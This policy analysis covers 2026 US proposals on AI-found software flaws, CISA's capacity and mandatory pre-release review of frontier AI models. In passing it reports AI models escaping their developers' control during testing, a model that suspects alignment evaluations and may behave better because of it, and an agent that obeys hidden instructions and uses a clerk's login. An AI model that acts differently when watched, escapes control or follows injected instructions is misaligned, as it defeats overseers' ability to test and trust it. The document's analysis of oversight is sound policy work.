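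CISA could help by warning customers when an update is crashing machines, as it already does when attackers are exploiting a flaw. It could also encourage vendors to publish their release stages and rollback plans. Requiring every company to use the same stages would be a mistake, because a browser maker can replace a bad update within hours, while a hospital may need a technician to visit each machine.

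### The May request for a national plan

The most detailed proposal for coordination came in a May 13 letter from 35 House members of both parties, led by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. They were responding to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to the letter, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model on April 7 (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

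The members asked the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to bring agencies and companies together, with CISA leading the work on flaws and repairs. They made seven requests:

| Request | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Handle large numbers of reports | Check them, remove duplicates, rank them and protect the details while developers prepare fixes |
| Identify critical software | Find the components that many systems depend on, without publishing a list of targets |
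| Help repair it | Give maintainers early access to AI tools, and help infrastructure operators test and install fixes |
| Control sensitive findings | Decide what to publish and what to share only with vendors or vetted defenders |
| Give defenders early access to models | Set rules for who qualifies and how a company withdraws access |
| Watch for sudden jumps in AI ability | Identify when a model crosses a new threshold and brief Congress |
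| Find legal barriers | Say where Congress needs to change the law |

Removing duplicate reports could save software maintainers a lot of work. If five companies run similar AI tools on the same program, its maintainers may get five reports of one flaw, each worded differently. A shared system could combine these before the maintainers read them. But it would hold details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The danger would be smaller if the vendor kept the working attack code and CISA received only a short description.

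The help with testing and installing fixes most directly addresses the conflict between speed and safety. Many infrastructure operators have old equipment and no spare to test updates on. CISA could, for example, arrange for a laboratory to test a fix on common water pump controllers, so that hundreds of utilities would not each have to risk testing it on equipment in use.

In the seventh request, the members asked whether the government has enough legal power when an attack is imminent and "involuntary patching may be necessary." A partial precedent dates from 2021, when the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft email servers without asking the owners first, though it did not install the missing security fixes. Installing a fix is riskier than deleting an intruder's file, because the government may not know what else the machine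 does. If Congress allows involuntary patching at all, it should require a court order and settle who pays when a fix causes an outage.

The members asked for a written response within 45 days, by June 27. It is unclear whether Cairncross sent one. The November proposal may be an attempt to put part of this plan into law.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act deals with weaknesses in AI models, such as prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, while the May letter mainly concerns ordinary software flaws that AI systems find.

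Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the bill with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. It would have NIST create a voluntary program for AI developers to report flaws, using processes similar to those of its existing vulnerability database. NIST would also study flaws across industries and report to Congress within three years, according to Ross's office. A substitute House version would require NIST to consult CISA's director.

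A shared reporting system makes sense because several products may use the same model, and a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. But fixing a model is harder than fixing ordinary software, because a model rarely has a faulty line of code to replace. Developers may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and neither is certain to stop a slightly different version of the trick. A public report of the trick could therefore help attackers for longer than a report of an ordinary software flaw would.

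The bill would also give NIST a second collection of flaws to manage, though Daniel says it lacks the resources to describe all the flaws in the first. Without extra money, the program could produce a long list that few people find useful. Because the program is voluntary, the companies with the most embarrassing flaws could stay out.

### Free AI tools for utilities

Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act is aimed at operators that cannot afford advanced AI. CISA would run a pilot giving critical infrastructure operators free access to frontier models and technical help to find and repair weaknesses, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small organizations would get priority. The four cosponsors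 include two Republicans, Don Bacon and Zach Nunn.

A total of $100 million over five years is small for the number of possible users. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, which would get less than $700 each if they split the money equally. If CISA spent $20,000 on each participant instead, it could help 5,000 organizations.

A pilot could still be worthwhile, but finding new flaws may not be what these utilities need most. In *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Gottheimer cites a CISA finding that more than one in ten water systems has a critical weakness, and that over 80 percent of those weaknesses involve software flaws discovered before 2017. He also says that the hackers who attacked water systems in at least a dozen states in the summer of 2026 found equipment connected directly to the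 internet, logged in and locked out the operators. A technician using a checklist could have found those exposed connections without a frontier model.

The technical help may therefore be more useful than the AI access. Gottheimer's separate Securing Our Critical Infrastructure Act would give small and medium-sized water and electric utilities a single point of contact at CISA and a rapid-response service. A utility with three employees would probably find this help easier to use than an AI model that lists 50 problems.

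### The law that protects information sharing

The liability shield in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also covers antitrust claims that could arise when competitors warn each other about a threat. The act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with several lapses in between.

The law is now due to expire on December 11, 2026. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House members introduced a stopgap spending bill on December 8 that would extend the law again and fund the government through March 19. A longer renewal has support from both parties and the Trump administration. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defense bill would add ten years, but the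 Senate version would not.

The main obstacle to a long extension is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any such extension to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency, since both are known as CISA. Prospects should improve in January, when Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who cosponsored a ten-year renewal, is expected to become chair.

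Business groups and practitioners differ on how much harm the uncertainty has done. In a November 1 letter, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change," though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His account is probably the better guide, because his members share this information for a living and, as a supporter of renewal, he has little reason to understate the harm.

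Renewing the law unchanged would not fully cover the coordination lawmakers want. The law's definition of a threat includes security vulnerabilities, so it protects a company that shares information about an unrepaired flaw, but it may not protect one that warns others about a faulty update. Congress could extend protection to such warnings when it updates the law.

### Whether CISA can do the work

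CISA has lost a third of its workforce, more than 1,000 people, during Trump's second term, according to Matishak and Smalley (2026) in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*. That leaves more than 2,000. Gottheimer says the administration has cut the agency's budget by $134 million and plans to cut another $700 million and 860 staff in the coming year. Matishak and Smalley put the budget cuts in the billions, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly $3 billion the agency received in 2024.

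*Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that the agency is also trying to hire hundreds of people while requesting less money in its budget plan. New employees would help, but they would need time to build the working relationships with companies that were lost when staff left.

CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, for the job (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nick Andersen has been acting director since February, and Matishak and Smalley describe him as effective and well liked. His legal term ran out on September 24, but the nomination restarted it. If the Senate adjourns without confirming LoSapio, Trump will have to nominate him again and Democrats will control the vote.

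Many Republicans supported cutting CISA because they believed its work against online disinformation had singled out conservatives and restricted free speech. The Biden administration denied this and said the work had already ended. Even if the critics were right, that would not justify losing people who handle software flaws. Some Republicans agree the cuts went too far. Bacon, who chairs a House cyber subcommittee, told a conference in May that the Trump administration had "weakened CISA" and that Congress should expand the agency's capabilities, MeriTalk reports. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said at the same event that CISA's capabilities had been "intentionally diminished."

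Other Republicans are more positive about the agency as it is. Andrew Garbarino, the House Homeland Security chairman, has praised Andersen's "exceptional leadership." Andy Ogles, who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, stressed CISA's role in judging how new technology can protect infrastructure, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). CISA also kept some services running through the cuts, including free vulnerability scans before the midterm elections. But Daniel says the agency now sends fewer alerts. The May letter also cites an April Axios report that CISA lacked access to Mythos, the model whose findings it was supposed to help manage.

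Walkinshaw's CISA Force Structure Assessment Act would require the agency to check whether it still has the people and skills it needs, including for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. If CISA examined one in ten of the roughly 300 flaws recorded each day and spent half a working day on each, a rough estimate is that it would need about 25 full-time specialists, which even a smaller CISA could probably find.

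Helping operators install the fixes would take far more people. If one in ten of the 150,000 water systems has a critical weakness and each of those needs three days of help, that comes to 45,000 working days, or a year's work for about 200 people. Hospitals, power companies and local governments would need help too.

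## Reviewing powerful AI models before release

When a new AI model can find thousands of software flaws, it matters whether defenders or attackers use it first. Rep. Josh Gottheimer wants a law that would guarantee the government early access to such models. He has given few details, but bills from other members of Congress show how a mandatory review might work.

### What Gottheimer has asked for

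Gottheimer objected to voluntary rules long before November. After the White House published a framework for federal AI law on March 20, 2026, he said voluntary standards "won't do the trick" in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026).

The executive order of June 2 was still voluntary. Charlie Bullock, writing for Lawfare, describes a testing program led by the NSA to measure how well frontier models can attack computer systems. He adds that senior officials had considered a mandatory system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them.

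Rep. Gottheimer described an alternative most fully in a statement his office issued the same day. He said models with dangerous capabilities, such as enabling cyberattacks or new biological weapons, "must be shared with the government and relevant critical infrastructure entities" before release. The process "can't be bureaucratic," he said, but it "shouldn't be optional." Anthropic had cooperated with the government over its Mythos model, but Gottheimer did not trust every developer to do the same.

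His November call for mandatory review adds little to this, and he does not appear to have published a bill to require it. His Stop Rogue AI Act deals with how organizations control agents.

Gottheimer has not specified how powerful a model must be to require review, who would test it, how long they would have, or what would happen if it did badly. "Shared" could mean that officials get to use the model for a few weeks but cannot stop the company from releasing it. "Review," the word in the November coverage, could mean that the company needs permission to release it. His June wording also includes infrastructure companies, which would help them prepare but would give many more people access to a dangerous model before release.

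### The bills in Congress

The closest match to Gottheimer's description is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Sen. Mark Warner introduced in July. It would require companies to give the NSA access to a frontier model before release. Infrastructure operators could also use a secure test-bed to see what the model might do to their systems.

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the June House draft in seven weeks, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, describes as fast for Congress. Trahan has since revised the bill,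 and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), so some may have changed.

The other two proposals are newer. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, who is a Republican, announced theirs on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is now a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. For both proposals, the table relies on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

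| | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who examines models** | The NSA | Private assessors with a federal license | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **When** | From at least 21 days before release | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
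| **Power to stop a release** | None based on test results | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | A model needs approval first | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
| **Covers models in internal use** | No | Yes | Not reported | Yes |

### Which models a company must submit, and when

Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do. The duty applies if the model performs, "or could be modified" to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This is sensible in principle, since those abilities are the reason for the review, but a company would need to test a model thoroughly to know whether it meets the definition. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop tests to decide which capabilities count. Its members would come from five government bodies, including CISA and the NSA,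 and from outside government, including AI companies.

However, the bill does not delay the start of the 21-day duty, even though the board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting. So for several months, companies would have to guess which models the law covered.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which a company can measure. Training must have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later training that substantially modifies the model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

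A threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as training methods improve. If a new method let a company build the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the model could fall below the threshold. The bill requires officials to consider such advances when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. Combining computing power with tests of a model's abilities would probably work better than using either alone. Computing power could identify models for a quick check, and their abilities could determine which ones need a full review.

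The two bills also differ on what a company submits. Warner's would have it provide the model's weights and any software the NSA needs to run them. His bill does not limit how much the company can change the model after submitting it, so a developer could add training in the final week and release a version the NSA never tested.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time it was released, but would not need anyone's approval to release it. The outside assessor would examine the company's safety practices as a whole, so a new model might come out months before the next scheduled report. The bill would reduce that gap by requiring assessors to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, and by letting officials order an extra assessment at any time. Even so, this system would be closer to regular inspection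 than to the review that Gottheimer wants.

### Who tests, and for which dangers

Senate negotiators working on a separate bill agreed in September that the government should be able to block some models but disagreed about who should test them, according to Stan (2026) in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in those talks, insisted that developers work with government experts.

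NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to test models before release, though Encode AI notes that these are voluntary. The NSA knows more than CAISI about hacking but much less about biology, and a company with foreign customers may hesitate to give its model to an intelligence agency.

Private assessors could draw on a wider range of experts and pay them more than the government can. But under the FRONTIER Act the developer hires the assessor, so a strict assessor may lose the next contract to a lenient one, as can happen with company auditors. To counter this, the bill would require assessors to be licensed and to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licenses if a model they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had identified the problem and the developer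 ignored them. Because assessors would be almost immune from lawsuits, the threat of losing their licenses would be their main incentive to be honest.

In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that placing truly independent monitors within AI companies was a promising alternative. The SAFE AI Act would do this with government employees. People who work beside the developers would see more than visitors do, although they might come to share the developers' outlook. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk.

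The choice of dangers matters as much as the choice of tester. The June order's program looks at cyberattacks, and Gottheimer adds biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
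- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The last item is much harder to test than the first. A biologist can check whether a model's instructions would work, but a model that behaves well under supervision may not behave well without it.

### Blocking a release and appealing

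Warner's bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. After testing a model, the NSA would give the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. A company that released a model without giving access for testing would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. The minimum for a full year would be $36.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, but the bill sets no maximum. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access.

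The penalty clause is also badly drafted. It penalizes each day that a model is available without the developer "having obtained" the NSA's guidance. If the NSA were slow to write that guidance, a company that had missed the deadline and then cooperated might keep paying penalties.

The FRONTIER Act sets out a fuller process for stopping a model:

1. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
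2. The secretary consults the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official, but does not need that official's agreement.
3. For a final order, the secretary explains the facts and reasons in writing. A provisional order needs only a preliminary basis.
4. The order takes effect when the company receives it. It must state what would get it lifted and describe any repair that would remove the danger.

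The order could restrict the model without banning it outright. For example, it could stop public access but let selected security companies use the model to find and fix flaws. This flexibility is valuable because a model that is good at finding flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

The bills differ in what happens when testing runs late. Under the MONITOR Act, the company must wait to release the model until testing is finished. Under Warner's bill, the company can release it once the 21 days are up, even if the NSA has not finished. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company doesn't have to wait at all, so the government must act quickly if it wants to stop a release. Requiring approval in advance protects the public most, but it also gives a slow agency the most power to delay a harmless product.

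Stan reports that the Senate negotiators would let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The FRONTIER Act also has procedures for setting aside, limiting or suspending an order. Hashim and colleagues do not describe an appeal under the other two bills.

Courts can check whether officials followed the law, but they are poorly placed to decide whether a model can break into a power company. A faster first step would be to have a second team repeat the disputed test within a week or so. If the test used classified methods, experts with security clearances could repeat it without giving the AI developer the details.

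None of the stronger review systems would start soon. If the president signed the SAFE AI Act on July 1, 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. With the same signing date, the FRONTIER Act would give officials until December 28, 2027, to write the main rules. Developers would then have up to a year to hire an assessor, counted from when the first suitable one got a license. By then, companies would probably have replaced today's models several times.

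### The White House accord

The administration has chosen a faster, weaker approach. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

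On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for settling exactly what they should check.

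The accord's advantage is that auditors should be in place quickly, about three months after the signing. But the December announcement concerns the companies' internal controls and does not give officials a right to refuse a particular model. Companies that have not signed have made no commitments under the accord. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already treat the government's opinion of a new model as more than advice, and the public has no written rules for judging how officials use that influence.

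Safety groups want the rules written into law. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. They said voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

Companies are also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Gottheimer's distinction between good and bad actors does not account for this problem, because a company can cooperate willingly with testers and still oppose giving them the power to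 block a release.

### What government testing has found

Britain's government has published some of the best evidence on what such tests can show. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one.

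Models improved very quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never beat the hard network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did at a median cost of $168, which would deter few criminals from trying.

Whether these models should fail a review depends on what the reviewer wants to measure. The institute switched off their safeguards, so its test measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A government that blocked every model with this ability would have blocked two that are already on the market and that benefit defenders. A better rule might allow release if the safeguards withstood a separate, determined attempt to break them. If anyone can download a model's weights, the test without safeguards is the right one, because users can remove the safeguards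 themselves.

The result also has two weaknesses that a company could raise on appeal. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result still matters, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and the institute says it supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities. But if a release depended on the result, the institute would need to fix the error and rerun the test.

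Testing whether a model will behave well is harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), also from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

The model may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested, so good behavior in the test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Bad behavior would be stronger evidence, because the model would have misbehaved even though it thought someone might be checking. Reviewers could reasonably block a model for failing such a test, but they should not approve one simply for passing.

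One remedy is to look separately at the cases in which the model showed no suspicion, but this can require many tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of 100 tasks when it does not suspect a test. Reviewers need about 300 such tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If the model is unsuspecting in only 4 percent of tasks, they have to run about 7,500. Even then, a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. More realistic tests, built from records of real work, would help more than running the same ones again.

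### Delay, secrets and political pressure

AI companies compete to release models first, so even a short wait can put a company at a disadvantage. For a company that releases a major model every two months, 21 days is about a third of the cycle. Much of that time would overlap with the company's own final testing, though, and defenders could use the wait to protect their systems. Three weeks would let them deal with some of the most dangerous flaws that a model like Mythos finds, but would not be enough to fix everything.

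Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, suggests that giving regulators early access to models and an advisory role could be better than giving them a veto, Encode AI reports. For example, she says CISA should have had access to Mythos so that it could coordinate the defense of infrastructure. This approach would provide much of the benefit with little delay, but it would not stop a company from ignoring the advice.

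Industry groups also worry about leaks. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, as saying that the June House draft's audits and data sharing could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk. The concern is strongest for Warner's bill, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model. Testing inside the company avoids making another copy of the weights. The FRONTIER Act seems to offer a fair compromise by letting developers impose reasonable security rules on assessors while requiring the assessors to report any limit that materially affected their work.

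The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that an American president with the power to withhold approval of AI models could favor friendly companies, or press a developer to change how its chatbot discusses politics. It notes that China began with fairly light registration and safety reviews of AI services, but Chinese regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

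This is a serious risk in any system where one official can block a release, and the FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to a member of the president's cabinet. Limiting review to a short list of physical and cyber dangers would make misuse more obvious. Written reasons would give a court something to examine, whereas informal pressure under a voluntary accord leaves less of a record.

### Finding enough testers

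A compulsory review could fail for lack of reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to make release depend on federal testing, and says the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a private assessment industry from scratch.

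Suppose those five laboratories each release six models a year that need review, and one team takes three weeks to test a model. That makes 30 reviews a year, and a team can do about 17, so two teams could manage if the releases came at regular intervals. But rivals often release models within days of each other. If four arrived in the same week, two teams would need six weeks to finish, twice as long as Warner's bill allows. Meeting the deadline would require more teams, some of which would be idle for part of the year, and that is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

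The FRONTIER Act needs fewer government testers, but it would give its new under secretary a lot of work. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists three sets of rules that the under secretary must write within 180 days. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, the July bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions. The bill lets the under secretary charge developers for the cost of registering them, but these fees would not pay for licensing assessors or reading their reports. Congress could fix this by making the fees cover the whole program.

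### Foreign models and open weights

The US government has limited power to enforce a review on a company in another country. The bills cover models that developers offer in "interstate or foreign commerce", wording that includes a Chinese model sold to American customers. The government could act against any US offices or customers the developer had, but it could not easily stop a laboratory in China from publishing a model's weights.

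Warner's bill lets a company avoid a fine by withdrawing its model within seven days. That makes sense for a chatbot on the company's own computers but little sense for an open-weight model, because nobody can take back the thousands of copies people have downloaded. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally extend to modified versions, but officials would still have to find them.

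Opponents can fairly argue that strict rules would burden American developers but not their foreign rivals. However, the most capable models are still American, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Reviewing American models first would show the government what attackers may soon be able to do with foreign ones, and give defenders time to prepare. Officials can also download an open-weight model on the day of its release and test it without anyone's permission. Review before release is especially important for open-weight models from American companies, because the weights can't be recalled once they are public.

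### Models that companies use before releasing them

A company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. Rep. George Whitesides' office points out in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the public does not always see the largest laboratories' most advanced systems. Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, want the government to monitor how capable AI systems are becoming at doing AI research by themselves.

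A review tied to release can come too late. In the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, so Warner's 21-day duty would not have applied. The SAFE AI Act's review would come earlier, before internal deployment, but OpenAI's models broke out while the company was testing them. Because testers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, the law would also need security rules for tests by companies and the government.

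The FRONTIER Act addresses internal use mainly through reporting. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks every three months, and the secretary could suspend internal use in an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation has separately proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

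The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Companies would resist this much more strongly than a 21-day wait, because it would affect how they build every later model.

### Why review does not replace investigation

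Reviewers examine a model before most customers have used it, so they can look only for dangers they have already thought of. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has called testing before release important but "not enough," according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He wants lawmakers to combine such testing with reports of harm from models in use, as regulators do with medicines.

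Reviews before release can miss rare failures that an investigator might catch later. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every million tasks. Reviewers who run 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If customers give the model five million tasks a day, it will make the mistake about five times a day, and an investigator who collects reports from different companies may soon notice a pattern.

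Other failures depend on how the customer sets up the model. A reviewer might discover that the model behind an agent like Letters-1 sometimes obeys hidden instructions, and could then warn every customer. But only an investigator who examined the benefits office's systems would discover that the agent was using a clerk's login. The investigator could then get the office to change the agent's permissions.

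Investigation has the opposite weakness, because it begins after the damage. People recover from a delayed payment or a day without email, so investigating afterward is tolerable in those cases. But waiting for damage is a poor way to learn that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Review is worthwhile mainly for dangers like that, where the first failure could be disastrous.

Reviewing models before release would probably not have prevented the November outages, since none of the public explanations identifies a frontier model as the cause. A board that could investigate accidents might have learned something from all four.

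Reviewers and investigators would still help each other. After an incident, investigators could describe what the model did in enough detail for reviewers to test later models for the same behavior. Investigators could learn from review records which version the government had examined and what warnings the developer had received. Warner's bill takes a first step by adding a NIST database of AI incidents, although reporting to it would be voluntary. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary and the attorney general access to assessors' full reports but does not mention an investigations board, so Congress would have to amend it to give the board the same access.
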